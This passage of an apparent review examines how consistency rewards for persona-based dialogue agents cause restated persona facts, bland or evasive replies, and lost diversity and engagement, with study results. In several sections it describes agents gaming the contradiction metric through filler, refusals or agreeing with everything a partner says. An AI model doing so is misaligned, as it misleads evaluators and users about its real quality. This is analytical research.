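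A model's design also affects how often it restates persona facts. Yavuz and colleagues built DeepCopy, which can choose each word from its general vocabulary or copy one from the persona facts or the conversation. They trained it only to imitate human replies. Raters found persona facts in 23% of its replies, compared with 5% for a similar model that couldn't copy. They also rated DeepCopy's replies as more appropriate, at 3.67 out of 5, compared with 3.32 for the other model and 4.40 for human replies. More copying can therefore improve a model that rarely mentions its persona.

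Yavuz and colleagues also looked at cases where raters preferred a simpler model's reply to DeepCopy's. In some, DeepCopy garbled a persona fact. It turned "I walk dogs for a living" into "I have a dog for a living", which scored far below a generic sentence about a dog named Radar. In others, it repeated a fact from the previous turn. For example, it said again that it wanted to become a lawyer, and raters preferred a reply that asked about the partner's hobbies. In most of the remaining cases, persona facts interrupted the flow of the conversation. The last two problems are forms of restating persona facts, but Yavuz and colleagues don't say how common each problem was.

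Agents can also copy too much from material other than personas. Li and colleagues tested an imitation-trained agent on conversations where one speaker could draw on Wikipedia passages. About 44% of the word sequences in its replies came from the passages or the earlier conversation, compared with 16% for human replies.

Imitation, human habits and copying mechanisms can all lead to restating, so finding it in an agent trained on a consistency reward doesn't prove that the reward caused it. Mesgar and colleagues' experiment is better evidence because it compares agents that started from the same model and trained on the same conversations. The shared data can explain why all of them tended to talk about their personas to some extent, but not why the entailment rate was 34% with the consistency score alone and 14% with the mixture.

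## Bland replies that avoid contradiction

A bland reply commits the speaker to nothing and adds no content. "I don't know", "that's nice" and "oh, okay" are bland in most conversations. NLI has no label for blandness. A classifier should label all three replies neutral towards a fact about repairing bicycles, but it should give the same label to "did the snow close the schools?" and "i went sledding and lost a glove", which give the partner something to answer or ask about.

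A high share of neutral labels doesn't prove that an agent is bland, because even the facts in one profile are usually neutral towards each other.

A contradiction penalty would make replies bland if new claims risk contradiction and filler does not, because an agent with no bonus for making new claims would then choose filler.

### The comedian from a small town

Adding new content to a reply is risky. For example, a London-born stand-up comedian in Shea and Yu's training data received a reward of −1 for expressing a wish for a big family and mentioning a small-town childhood.

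Shea and Yu don't mark which fact the −1 is based on, but the London fact is the only plausible candidate. The other four concern a gig at a local theatre, the comedy work, a favourite drink and small television roles, and none of them conflicts with a small-town childhood or with wanting a big family. The London fact probably falls under the rule about clashing places of origin. If the reply does too, the pair receives the contradiction label automatically.

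The worker who wrote the reply may never have seen the London fact. Dialogue NLI links an utterance to a fact only if that fact was in the speaker's own profile, so this worker was probably playing someone from a small town. The reply probably became a contradiction only when Shea and Yu added the London fact to the profile.

The reward applies to the whole reply, so training also makes the harmless remark about a big family less likely. If the worker had stopped there, the reply would presumably have been neutral, and Shea and Yu would have left it out of training. Because the worker added a compatible detail about the speaker's childhood, the model learns to avoid the reply.

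Doubtful labels of this kind are common. About a third of the Dialogue NLI test pairs that the clashing-objects rule labelled as contradictions failed the human check, compared with 12% of pairs where only a number differed. The workers may have disagreed for various reasons, but a classifier trained on unchecked labels will learn some labelling mistakes.

### Some claims are safer than others

The risk of contradiction depends on the wording as well as the subject. Under the rules, two different favourite sports contradict each other, but two sports that someone likes do not. Having a dog neither implies nor contradicts having a sister. An agent could therefore avoid many penalties and still add new content by talking about its pets and relatives instead of its home town and career.

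Large language models may face a similar trade-off. *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning* compares three models before any consistency training. In open-ended conversation, Llama-8B had an average consistency score of 0.62 out of 1, compared with 0.87 for the much smaller Gemma-2B and 0.96 for Mistral-7B. The paper describes Llama's replies as qualitatively more complex and suggests a trade-off between richness and stability. The scores fit that explanation, but the three models differ in many other ways that could also explain them.

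The judge in that work agreed with people on 75% of judgements about whether casual conversation fitted the persona, compared with 90% for tutoring conversations. People often disagreed with each other about casual conversation too, so a better judge might not remove the risk to new content.

### How safe filler is

The Dialogue NLI rules make greetings and similar remarks neutral, so filler is about as safe as the argument assumes. For Mesgar and colleagues' fluency-only agent, 99.35% of comparisons were neutral and 0.20% were contradictions, which suggests that an agent can avoid contradictions by rarely talking about itself. But its reward didn't penalize contradictions, so a penalty can't explain this behavior.

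Filler can also contradict the agent's profile. Suppose the profile includes "i hate mushrooms", and the agent's partner says they could eat mushrooms every day. If the agent replies "me too!", it contradicts its profile. But the classifier isn't given the partner's message, and "me too!" doesn't mention mushrooms. The classifier will probably label the reply neutral, so the agent can claim to like everything its partner likes without being penalized.

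### What happens without a bonus

The weakest assumption is that the agent will choose filler, because the penalty discourages claims that risk contradiction but doesn't determine what the agent writes instead. A model that already tends to copy its profile could become more repetitive, while one that tends to write "I don't know" could become blander.

Welleck and colleagues' filter, which penalized contradictions and gave no bonuses, mostly replaced contradictions with persona facts. On their test set about possessions, pets and family, the share of top-ranked replies that stated the relevant persona fact rose from 55.2% to 74.6%. The share of unrelated replies rose only from 12.3% to 16.4% on that set, and by only about one percentage point on two others, about likes and personal attributes.

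In this test, the filter could easily replace a contradiction with a persona fact, because the human reply always stated one and ten others in the list of 31 candidates stated the same fact. The unrelated replies were random human messages, so they weren't necessarily bland. In live conversations, where the filter had no specially prepared list, judges marked 35% of the agent's utterances as consistent with its persona, up from 27% without the filter. This share would probably not have risen if the filter had mainly replaced contradictions with filler.

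### Unlikelihood training

Unlikelihood training, which Li and colleagues adapted to dialogue, is a closer test than a filter because it changes the model itself. It adds a second term to the ordinary imitation loss:

loss = imitation loss − α × [log(1 − p(w₁)) + … + log(1 − p(wₙ))]

Here w₁ to wₙ are the words of a contradicting reply, p is the probability the model gives each one, and α sets the strength of the penalty. With α = 1, a word with a probability of 0.9 adds about 2.3 to the loss, while one with a probability of 0.1 adds about 0.1. Training therefore lowers the probability of contradictions that the model is likely to produce.

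The penalty covers every word of the contradiction, including harmless ones, which Shea and Yu warn can make replies incoherent. Li and colleagues' imitation term counteracts this by also training the model to reproduce sentences that entail the premise or are neutral towards it. Entailment earns no explicit bonus, but the training data for the two-sentence task contained about 200,000 entailing examples and 110,000 neutral ones, so the model had more practice at stating known facts.

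Li and colleagues tested the method on pairs of sentences and on full PersonaChat conversations. The table shows perplexity before and after unlikelihood training. Higher perplexity means the model finds a sentence less likely. "Same fact" sentences share a Dialogue NLI triple but come from different conversations.

| Continuation | Sentence pairs, before | Sentence pairs, after | Full conversations, before | Full conversations, after |
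|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same fact | 17.5 | 26.6 | 23.3 | 21.5 |
| Neutral | 36.7 | 39.4 | 45.1 | 40.3 |
| Contradicting | 12.5 | 248.9 | 35.9 | 63.5 |

The model learned to avoid contradictions, but the effect was much smaller in full conversations, where it ranked a neutral continuation above a contradiction 69.8% of the time, up from 36.8%. Its perplexity on ordinary human replies rose only from 11.4 to 11.8, so it could still predict what people write.

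None of these results measures blandness. Li and colleagues scored the contradiction-trained model on sentences it was given rather than on replies it wrote. Neutral continuations became slightly more likely in full conversations, but so did continuations that stated a known fact. A neutral continuation can also contain a lot of new content.

In separate experiments, Li and colleagues did look at generated replies when they used unlikelihood training to reduce copying and repetition. They penalised word sequences already used in the persona or conversation to reduce copying, and sequences already used in the same reply to reduce repetition. On PersonaChat, the copying penalty cut copied sequences from 11.3% to 3.3%, and the repetition penalty cut repeated ones from 2.1% to 0.05%. With both penalties, 3.5% of sequences were copied and 0.2% were repeated. Word overlap with the human replies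 hardly changed.

In conversations based on Wikipedia passages, penalizing only copying roughly halved it, from 44.1% to 22.9%, but repetition within replies rose from 1.4% to 3.7%.

Li and colleagues also tried to reduce the overuse of common words, a symptom of blandness. The most frequent words make up 40% of human usage but made up 49% of the imitation-trained model's. The researchers penalised words in proportion to their overuse, and a strong penalty brought the figure down to 43%, while perplexity rose from 11.4 to 12.5. People who compared conversations said they would rather talk at length to agents trained with this penalty than to the original. Li and colleagues could have used the same word frequencies to test whether the contradiction penalty made replies blander, but they report them only for the vocabulary experiment.

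### How far a bonus discourages filler

Mesgar and colleagues expected their entailment bonus to discourage replies such as "I don't know", and neutral comparisons did become less common under their combined reward.

The bonus for entailing persona facts may be too small to outweigh the high fluency scores of bland replies. The fluency score, weighted 0.22, is (4 − L)/4, where L is a reply's average loss per word under a language model. As an invented example, suppose a stock phrase has a loss of 1 and a restated persona fact has a loss of 3. The phrase earns 0.22 × 0.75 = 0.165 for fluency, and the restatement earns 0.22 × 0.25 = 0.055. Entailing one of four facts with 0.9 confidence adds 0.09, which brings the restatement to 0.145. If the two replies score equally on topic and non-repetition, the stock phrase earns the higher reward.

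In Shea and Yu's ranking test, training with rewards for entailment and penalties for contradiction reduced the share of neutral replies ranked first from 13.3% to 5.4% or 4.4%, depending on how the method weighted its examples. With Welleck and colleagues' filter, which used only penalties, the share of unrelated replies rose slightly. This difference would be expected if rewarding entailment matters, but the experiments used different models and only one involved training. Shea and Yu also acknowledge that a neutral reply is sometimes best, but their test couldn't credit one because every human reply in it stated a persona fact.

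### Counting evasive answers

An evaluation that counts only contradictions will overrate an agent that avoids questions. Kim, Im and colleagues (2026) designed the interview in *PICON* to prevent this. A large language model asks each character ten questions about topics such as age, work and family, then 40 follow-up questions based on the answers. Another model checks each answer against everything the character said earlier. Under its instructions, refusals and admissions of ignorance are not contradictions.

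PICON combines two rates into a score for internal consistency:

internal consistency = 2 × C × N / (C + N)

Cooperativeness (C) is the share of questions that receive a substantive answer. N is the share of turns after the first substantive answer that contradict nothing said earlier. The score is the harmonic mean of C and N, which stays low if either is low. An agent that answers one question out of 50 and refuses the rest would have C = 0.02 and N = 1, for a score of about 0.04.

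The researchers interviewed 63 people and ten characters from each of eight groups of agents. The table gives the average scores for people and four of the groups.

| Group | Cooperativeness | Non-contradiction | Internal consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.86 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Character.ai | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| Nemotron Personas | 0.71 | 0.97 | 0.81 |
| Twin 2K 500 | 0.38 | 0.98 | 0.53 |
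| Consistent LLM | 0.20 | 0.96 | 0.31 |

Consistent LLM, the agent from *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning*, contradicted itself slightly less often than people did but gave a substantive answer only a fifth of the time. Putting its two average rates into the formula gives 2 × 0.20 × 0.96 / 1.16 = 0.33. The published score of 0.31 is lower because it averages the scores of the ten individual characters. A simple average of the two rates would have been higher, at 0.58.

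Other results from the interviews suggest that the agent's low contradiction rate is due in large part to its lack of usable answers. Only 18% of its turns contained a claim that the researchers could look up online, compared with 51% for people. When the interviewer repeated the ten opening questions at the end, 14% of the agent's answers matched the originals, compared with 94% for people.

This doesn't prove that the consistency reward made the agent evasive. Kim, Im and colleagues didn't interview the same model without that training, and many of the agent's uncooperative answers were irrelevant rather than bland. Twin 2K 500, which uses prompting instead of persona training, also had few contradictions and low cooperativeness.

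PICON counts irrelevant answers as uncooperative, so it can penalise an agent that recites its profile as well as one that says "I don't know". But it suits interviews better than small talk, where an agent that responds to a question with a good question may keep the conversation going without giving a substantive answer.

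## Loss of diversity

An agent that keeps restating its persona facts and one that keeps saying "that's nice" both reuse many of the same phrases. Researchers often measure this with distinct-2, the number of different two-word sequences in a set of replies divided by the total number of these sequences. Some divide by the number of words instead, which gives a lower value.

Suppose an agent gives two replies, "i fix airplanes" and "i fix cars". Together they contain four two-word sequences: "i fix", "fix airplanes", "i fix" and "fix cars". Three of the four are distinct, so distinct-2 is 3/4 = 0.75. If the agent said "i fix airplanes" both times, distinct-2 would be 2/4 = 0.5.

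### What distinct-2 misses

Distinct-2 can be high even when an agent recites its profile on every turn. An agent that says "i fix airplanes", "my records are vinyl" and "junk cars suit me" over three turns repeats no two-word sequence, so it scores 1 regardless of what its partner was talking about. Paraphrasing a profile fact also keeps the score high, because "i fix airplanes" and "repairing planes is my job" have no two-word sequence in common.

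Distinct-2 can also be high when agents merely restate their profiles, because researchers usually calculate it over replies from many conversations, each with a different profile. If three characters answer "hello" with "i fix airplanes", "i walk dogs" and "i teach piano", all six word pairs are distinct and distinct-2 is 6/6 = 1. If all three answer "that sounds nice", there are only two distinct pairs among the six and distinct-2 is 2/6 = 0.33. Distinct-2 is therefore better at detecting stock phrases than recited profile facts.

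Song and colleagues tested models on conversations with 200 personas, and their results fit this. They report distinct-2 multiplied by 10,000. On that scale, a model that was not given the persona scored 473, a similar model with the persona facts in its input scored 719, and DeepCopy, which can copy words directly from the facts, scored 863. Some of the extra variety probably came from the profiles.

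Distinct-2 also tends to fall as the set of replies grows, because common word pairs such as "i am" recur. Its values are comparable only between models that replied to the same test conversations.

### Consistency with and without a naturalness score

Song and colleagues tested how each part of their reward affected diversity. Their generator is a recurrent network, which reads its input one word at a time and updates a running summary. The input is the persona facts followed by the partner's message, and an attention mechanism lets the generator refer back to individual words as it writes. The generator is small by current standards, with two layers of 500 units and a vocabulary of 18,300 words. The researchers pretrained it on two million exchanges from film subtitles before training it on PersonaChat.

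The naturalness scorer is a second recurrent network. Its score is the estimated probability that a person wrote a given finished reply. The two networks train adversarially. The scorer learns to tell human replies from the generator's latest ones, the generator learns to write replies that score higher, and the scorer then trains on those new replies.

Song and colleagues tried giving the scorer the partner's message as well, but left the message out because it hardly improved the scorer's accuracy. As a result, neither half of the reward measures whether a reply answers the partner. The naturalness score can still discourage repetition, because if the generator uses the same few sentences everywhere, they will recur throughout the scorer's machine-written examples, and the scorer can learn to recognize them.

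The researchers also compared two NLI classifiers. The weaker one, a small recurrent network, labeled 81.26% of the Dialogue NLI test pairs correctly. The stronger one, a fine-tuned version of the pretrained language model BERT, labeled 89.14% correctly. The table gives the results for each combination. "Similarity" uses word vectors to measure how close the agent's reply is in meaning to the human reply, with higher values for closer replies. Lower perplexity is better.

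| Training | Distinct-2 | Perplexity | Similarity | Entailing | Contradicting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generator without rewards | 823 | 34.5 | 63.8 | 13.23% | 12.08% |
| Naturalness only | 1078 | 32.3 | 64.8 | 14.01% | 11.32% |
| Consistency only, weaker classifier | 639 | 40.9 | 60.3 | 16.98% | 7.52% |
| Consistency only, stronger classifier | 517 | 41.3 | 59.9 | 17.13% | 7.19% |
| Both scores, weaker classifier | 1289 | 30.2 | 66.7 | 18.71% | 5.93% |
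| Both scores, stronger classifier | 1275 | 29.9 | 66.9 | 19.07% | 5.56% |

Training on consistency alone with the stronger classifier reduced distinct-2 by 37%. Perplexity and similarity also worsened, so the agent improved only on the two things its reward measured.

Restating persona facts probably explains only part of the lost diversity. In all six versions, about three quarters of the replies were neutral, and the share of entailing replies rose by only 3.9 percentage points. Even if the 17% of replies that entailed a persona fact had added no new sequences, distinct-2 would probably have fallen by less than the observed 37%. The neutral replies must have become less varied too, although these figures can't show whether they were bland, garbled or just longer.

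Adding the naturalness score more than reversed the loss. Distinct-2 rose from 517 to 1275, higher than with the naturalness score alone, and contradictions became even rarer. The most consistent agent in this experiment was also one of the most varied, possibly because the NLI classifier, which learned from human-written sentences, judges natural replies more accurately than odd ones.

Diversity was lower with the stronger classifier (517) than with the weaker one (639). A more accurate classifier might give more confident scores and so push the generator harder towards a few safe sentences. But this is a single comparison, and the gap of 122 is not much larger than the gap between two very similar models. Song and colleagues' generator and one of their baselines have much the same design, and both put the persona facts before the message, yet they scored 823 and 719. With the naturalness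 score included, the classifiers differed by only 14. The fall from 823 to 517 is much larger than any of these differences, so it is less likely to be due to chance.

The choice of model mattered at least as much as the reward. Without any reward, a Transformer, the design behind today's large language models, scored 1505 on distinct-2 and had a perplexity of 28.1, both better than the full system. But it contradicted its persona in 9% of replies, compared with 5.56% for the full system. Song and colleagues didn't train the Transformer with their reward, so the experiment doesn't show whether a consistency score would have reduced its diversity too.

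### Human ratings of the full system

Five judges rated 100 replies from each model. They gave a reply 0 if it contradicted the persona, was irrelevant or was ungrammatical. They gave it 1 if it was relevant but uninformative, and 2 if it was relevant and informative.

| Model | Rated 0 | Rated 1 | Rated 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent model with persona, no reward | 22.4% | 48.2% | 29.4% | 1.068 |
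| Transformer, no reward | 21.2% | 45.8% | 33.0% | 1.118 |
| Both scores, weaker classifier | 18.2% | 44.0% | 37.8% | 1.196 |
| Both scores, stronger classifier | 18.0% | 43.6% | 38.4% | 1.204 |

A rating of 1 roughly describes a bland reply, and the full system received slightly fewer 1s than the models without a reward. It received the top rating on about five more replies in a hundred than the Transformer did, a difference that could be due to chance. Song and colleagues suggest that the Transformer lost points because it asked more questions, which judges found less informative than statements. A good question could therefore receive the same rating as a bland reply such as "that's nice".

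The judges didn't rate the consistency-only versions, so it isn't known how noticeable their loss of diversity was. The judges also saw the replies in random order, which would have made it hard to spot an agent repeating itself over a conversation.

### Multi-turn training of a large language model

*Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning* trained a much larger Transformer, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, in two stages. First, the model learned to imitate about 39,000 lines of dialogue that Llama, Gemma and Mistral models had written while playing assigned characters. It then held new conversations with a fixed partner model and was trained on them with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm, using a judge's score for each line as the reward.

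The judge, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, applied the paper's three measures: whether a line fits the character's background (prompt-to-line consistency), whether it fits the agent's earlier lines (line-to-line consistency) and whether the agent answers questions about the character correctly (Q&A consistency). For the Q&A measure, the judge wrote five multiple-choice questions, and the agent answered them with the character's background still in context.

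In casual conversation, the judge's decisions matched people's on 94% of line-to-line checks but only 50% of Q&A checks. There are also errors in its scoring of prompt-to-line consistency, the training reward. In one published tutoring conversation, the judge's explanations describe three of the student's five lines as fitting the student's learning style, yet all three are labeled contradictions.

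The table shows prompt-to-line consistency, on a scale from 0 to 1, before training and after each stage.

| Conversation | Untrained | Imitation only | Imitation, then PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended | 0.619 | 0.980 | 0.981 |
| Tutoring | 0.824 | 0.826 | 0.994 |
| Mental health | 0.657 | 0.561 | 0.904 |

According to the abstract, inconsistency fell by more than 55%, but in the mental health conversations the inconsistent share of lines fell by 72%, from 0.343 to 0.096.

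In open-ended conversation, the setting most like PersonaChat, almost all of the reported 58.5% improvement came from imitation. PPO with the consistency reward added only 0.001. A larger model may not need the training, since a 70-billion-parameter Llama scored 0.974 without it. The reward made a clear difference in the other two settings, where imitation alone barely helped or made the model less consistent.

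### What the consistency scores leave unknown

The paper doesn't report distinct-2 or a repetition rate for the trained Llama model, either of which would help show whether it lost diversity. Before training, Llama was less consistent than Mistral but more diverse, and it was then trained partly on Mistral's lines. Its consistency could have risen because it kept its facts straight, because its lines became less varied, like Mistral's, or both.

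A published sample conversation with a perfect consistency score illustrates the problem, though the paper doesn't say which model wrote it, so it isn't evidence about the effect of training. The character, Anaís, is a social work student in Chicago who enjoys yoga, street art and the poems of Pablo Neruda. But all five of her lines are about food bringing people or cultures together, and two of them begin by thanking her partner for his interest in her story. The judge evaluated each line without the surrounding conversation, so the score couldn't reflect the repetition.

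Line-to-line consistency might not reveal a loss of diversity either. In long conversations with the untrained Llama and Mistral models, this score rose as prompt-to-line consistency fell. The researchers suggest that the lines that departed from the persona still agreed with each other. But the score would also rise if a model repeated itself more as a conversation went on.

One of the paper's two checks of general quality is AlpacaEval-2, a test in which a language model compares answers to instructions. After an adjustment for length, the trained model won 22.49% of comparisons and the untrained model won 22.92%. Training apparently did little harm to the model's ability to follow instructions, but this test doesn't involve long conversations in character.

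For the other check, GPT-4o-mini rated ten of the trained model's conversations in each setting. Open-ended conversations scored 100% for clarity, 84% for engagement, 72% for informativeness and 68% for variety of strategy. Mental health conversations scored only 35% for informativeness and 40% for adaptivity. A repetitive patient would be expected to get low scores like these, but the researchers didn't rate the untrained model in the same way, so it's unclear whether training caused them.

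Work on other tasks gives some reason to expect a loss of diversity. *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025) cites several studies in which reinforcement learning, and sometimes supervised training, improved a language model's main score but made its outputs less diverse. Comparing the persona-trained Llama model's wording across turns before training, after imitation and after PPO could show whether it also became less diverse.

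A judge that sees more context might still favor overdone characters. *Structured Style-Rewrite with Chain-of-Thought Planning for Low-Resource Character Dialogue* (2026) reports that GLM-4.7 received the top persona score for a reply full of character markers and unrelated content. The paper uses this case to explain why a competing system outscored its own, so its criticism of the judge may be biased. The task was also to rewrite text in a character's style, not to keep to a list of facts.

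### Consistency gains without a measured loss

Other recent work did measure diversity and found that it can survive training for consistency. In *Score Before You Speak*, Saggar, Darling and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B without reinforcement learning or an NLI reward. They took human replies from PersonaChat, replaced one noun at a time with a word chosen by another language model, and scored each altered reply by its closeness in meaning to the original. During training, the model's input included this score along with the persona and the conversation. For testing, they set the score to 1.0, the score that unaltered human replies always had in training.

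On PersonaChat, the model's NLI-based consistency score was 64.47, compared with 57.93 after ordinary training on the same conversations. Distinct-2 rose slightly, from 18.91% to 19.50%. On a related dataset with rephrased personas, consistency rose from 64.07 to 73.11 and distinct-2 from 22.43% to 23.09%. Human raters also found the model's replies more consistent and more relevant to the conversation.

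The same experiments show that a higher distinct-2 doesn't always mean better replies. When Saggar and colleagues trained on the altered replies without showing the model their scores, distinct-2 on PersonaChat reached 20.99, the highest value of all, but consistency fell to 43.16. The altered replies contained wrong nouns, which also add variety. The researchers caution that measures like distinct-2 may mislead because they aren't calculated relative to human replies.

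*Persona-Aware Alignment Framework for Personalized Dialogue Generation* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of replies to make the preferred one more likely relative to the other. In each pair, a person wrote the preferred reply and a model that couldn't see the persona wrote the other. Human replies often mention a persona fact, so this method also encourages self-disclosure, but they include all the other things people say too.

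The measure of diversity was entropy, which is high when a text uses many different word sequences about equally often and low when a few dominate. Adding the preference training raised Llama 3.1 8B's entropy from 7.12 to 7.27, while its C score, which counts entailed facts minus contradicted ones, rose from 0.641 to 0.909. The much smaller GPT-2 also improved on both measures. However, nonsense can also raise entropy. A competing method had higher entropy on GPT-2 partly because many of its replies contained strange symbols.

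Prompting alone gave a different pattern. When Li, Liu and colleagues added two example conversations to GPT-3.5's prompt, its consistency (C score) on PersonaChat rose from 0.809 to 0.884 and its entropy fell from 8.65 to 5.01. GPT-4o mini and Gemini Flash also became more consistent and less varied. But Llama 3.1 8B became less varied and less consistent, so a drop in variety doesn't guarantee a more consistent agent. The examples may have lowered entropy simply by leading the models to write shorter replies.

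Neither distinct-2 nor entropy would detect the restated profile facts in one of the paper's examples. The agent works in healthcare and has a dog named Pedro. Its partner, a vet who has already mentioned having a dog, says they live in Florida, where there are lots of doctors. After preference training, Llama replies that it loves Florida and has a dog named Pedro, then asks whether its partner has any pets. GPT-2 and DialoGPT, trained the same way, also mention Pedro. Without preference training, Llama says it is a nurse in Texas. The NLI score counts this as a contradiction, although a nurse works in healthcare and the profile gives no location for the character.

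## Loss of engagement

Engagement is how much people enjoy talking to an agent, and researchers usually measure it by asking them after a chat. In *What makes a good conversation?*, people answered "How much did you enjoy talking to this user?" on a scale from 1 ("not at all") to 4 ("a lot"). They also rated the agent's fluency, or how naturally it spoke English. One simple agent scored 3.20 out of 4 for fluency but only 2.31 for engagement.

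Varied wording doesn't guarantee engagement either. An agent pushed to use very rare words often wrote nonsense and scored 2.40 for engagement.

### How repetition affects enjoyment

The agents in that study had no consistency reward. The researchers started with a small recurrent network trained to imitate Twitter exchanges and PersonaChat conversations, then varied its behavior to make 28 versions. More than 100 crowdworkers rated each version after a six-turn chat.

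To reduce repetition, they adjusted the score of each word the agent might write next:

score = log p(word) + weight × feature

The feature is 1 if the word would complete a two-word sequence from one of the agent's earlier messages, and 0 otherwise. A weight of −3.5 makes such a word about 33 times less likely relative to other words. To control how often the agent asked questions, the researchers instead trained it with labels for different rates of questions, then chose a label for each chat.

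The table gives average ratings, statistically corrected for harsh and lenient raters. Repetition is rated from 1 to 3, where higher means less repetitive, and the other qualities from 1 to 4. The versions with rarer words and more questions also include the repetition control.

| Version | Avoiding repetition | Engagement | Fluency | Listening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original agent | 2.08 | 2.29 | 3.09 | 2.47 |
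| Repetition control | 2.86 | 2.82 | 3.53 | 3.10 |
| Rarer words | 2.84 | 2.96 | 3.45 | 3.20 |
| More questions | 2.81 | 2.99 | 3.54 | 3.11 |
| Human partner | 2.79 | 3.04 | 3.36 | 3.32 |

About 47% of the original agent's two-word sequences had already appeared in its earlier messages, compared with 5% for people. Controlling repetition raised engagement by 0.53, about three quarters of the best version's total gain. Milder controls helped less, with engagement at 2.54 when the agent still repeated about 20% of its sequences.

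The extra gains from rarer words and more questions are less certain, because each score has a margin of roughly 0.1. The best version asked a question in about 66% of its messages, and engagement fell to 2.74 when nearly every message contained one.

Mildly bland replies did little harm to engagement scores. The researchers measured specificity by how rare an agent's words were. Workers gave a version trained to use common words 2.93 for engagement, slightly above the 2.82 for a version with only repetition control. But when other workers compared two conversations side by side, 75.5% found the agent with rarer words more interesting than the one with only repetition control. People who talk to only one agent may not notice that it is slightly dull.

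Making replies closer in meaning to the partner's last message didn't improve engagement. A moderate setting lowered engagement from 2.97 to 2.83, and workers didn't rate the agent as a better listener. The researchers suggest that the setting led to odder wording, which bothered workers more than a generic, off-topic reply did.

Workers also guessed which of two profiles the agent had been given. They were right 87% of the time for the simple agent, which had the engagement score of 2.31, and 80% of the time for the most engaging version. An agent can therefore make its persona easy to recognize without being enjoyable to talk to.

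These results suggest that agents will be less engaging if they keep restating the same persona fact. However, the repetition control only detects repeated wording, so the study doesn't show how much users mind hearing the same fact paraphrased.

### Two ways to train on the same reward

Shea and Yu tested more directly how a consistency reward affects users. They took the three-billion-parameter version of BlenderBot 3, which had already learned to imitate PersonaChat conversations, and trained it on about 42,000 human replies, each with a reward of 1 or −1. They turned off its memory and internet search modules, which often made mistakes, to help isolate the effect of the persona.

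Training on existing replies is cheaper than having the bot generate new ones, but it creates a mismatch. The goal is to improve the replies the bot would give, while the examples are replies that people gave. A standard correction, called importance sampling, gives each example a weight:

weight = probability under the bot / probability under the people who wrote the examples

The top number is easy to compute, but the bottom one is unknown. Shea and Yu tried two ways around this.

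The first, GOLD, comes from *Text Generation by Learning from Demonstrations* (Pang and He, 2020). It treats all the human examples as equally likely, so the denominator is the same for every example and can be ignored. The weight of each word is then the probability that the bot gives it.

Shea and Yu devised the second method, VaRMI. They assumed that the bot already wrote much like the people who wrote the good examples, so the two probabilities would be about equal. VaRMI therefore gives every word in an entailing reply a weight of 1. For contradictions, it uses the same weights as GOLD.

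The reward then determines whether training makes the word more or less likely. The table shows the reward multiplied by the weight for words with different probabilities. In ordinary imitation, this product would be 1 for every word.

| Type of reply | Probability of the word | GOLD | VaRMI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entails a persona fact | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Entails a persona fact | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Contradicts a persona fact | 0.9 | −0.9 | −0.9 |
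| Contradicts a persona fact | 0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 |

Both methods discourage contradictions most strongly when the bot is likely to write them. They differ in what they learn from good replies. GOLD gives little weight to words the bot didn't expect, while VaRMI learns from them exactly as ordinary imitation would. (In practice, Shea and Yu also set a small minimum weight so that training wouldn't become too slow.)

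Shea and Yu designed VaRMI to make the weights vary less. The weights' standard deviation was 3.81 times their average under GOLD and 1.91 times under VaRMI, mainly because VaRMI sets about half of its weights to 1.

### Similar rankings, different losses

The table shows how often each type of reply came first in Shea and Yu's ranking test. "Same fact" excludes the actual human reply, which has its own column. "Online reward" is the bot trained with Song and colleagues' consistency reward alone.

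| Bot | Human reply | Same fact | Neutral | Contradicting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BlenderBot 3 | 26.6% | 29.5% | 13.3% | 30.6% |
| Online reward | 27.5% | 30.4% | 10.9% | 31.2% |
| GOLD | 37.5% | 37.3% | 5.4% | 19.9% |
| VaRMI | 37.6% | 37.6% | 4.4% | 20.3% |

GOLD and VaRMI both improved significantly on the original bot by every measure, which the online reward did not. None of the differences between GOLD and VaRMI were significant.

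The two methods affected the training loss differently, though. On a separate set of 5,000 examples, VaRMI lowered the loss on entailing replies and nearly doubled it on contradictions, as Shea and Yu had hoped. GOLD raised the loss on both, but more on contradictions, which means it made the entailing human replies less likely overall.

Shea and Yu suggest that GOLD may have slightly discouraged the bot from choosing entailing replies. But the bot ranked such replies first more often after GOLD training, so it hadn't become less likely to draw on its persona. Pang and He offer another explanation. When they used GOLD to train a model to write questions about a passage, its questions became closer to human ones, but its perplexity on human questions rose from 29 to 158. The model had become very good at predicting easy words and much worse at predicting difficult ones.

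### Ninety conversations

Shea and Yu then recruited 90 people, mostly college students, and randomly assigned 30 to each of three bots: the original, GOLD and VaRMI. No one chatted with the online-reward bot, so the effect of that training on engagement is unknown.

Each person chatted with the bot for at least seven turns, then saw its profile for the first time. They rated the quality of the conversation and how well the bot had represented its persona, both from 1 to 5. Quality is broader than enjoyment, but it is the trial's closest measure of engagement. The calibrated scores are adjusted for differences between raters.

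| Bot | Quality, raw | Quality, calibrated | Consistency, raw | Consistency, calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BlenderBot 3 | 3.20 | 3.18 | 3.67 | 3.66 |
| GOLD | 2.77 | 2.72 | 4.30 | 4.23 |
| VaRMI | 3.33 | 3.35 | 3.97 | 3.99 |

The GOLD bot scored highest on consistency and lowest on quality. Its high consistency score may reflect too much talk about the persona, because a bot can represent its persona thoroughly by reciting its whole profile.

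Shea and Yu compared the trained bots with the original and marked only significant improvements. GOLD's gain in consistency was significant in both the raw and calibrated scores. VaRMI's gains in quality and consistency were significant only after calibration. Shea and Yu report no test of GOLD's drop in quality.

The published averages and standard deviations allow a rough test of the raw quality scores. GOLD's drop of 0.43 has a p-value of about 0.14, and VaRMI's gain of 0.13 has one of about 0.6, so chance could explain either. The gap of 0.56 between GOLD and VaRMI has a p-value of about 0.05, which is the usual threshold for significance.

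Calibration reduced the standard deviations from about 1 to less than 0.3, which made small differences look more certain. If the smaller figures measure the uncertainty of each average rather than the spread of individual ratings, VaRMI's calibrated quality gain of 0.17 could also be due to chance.

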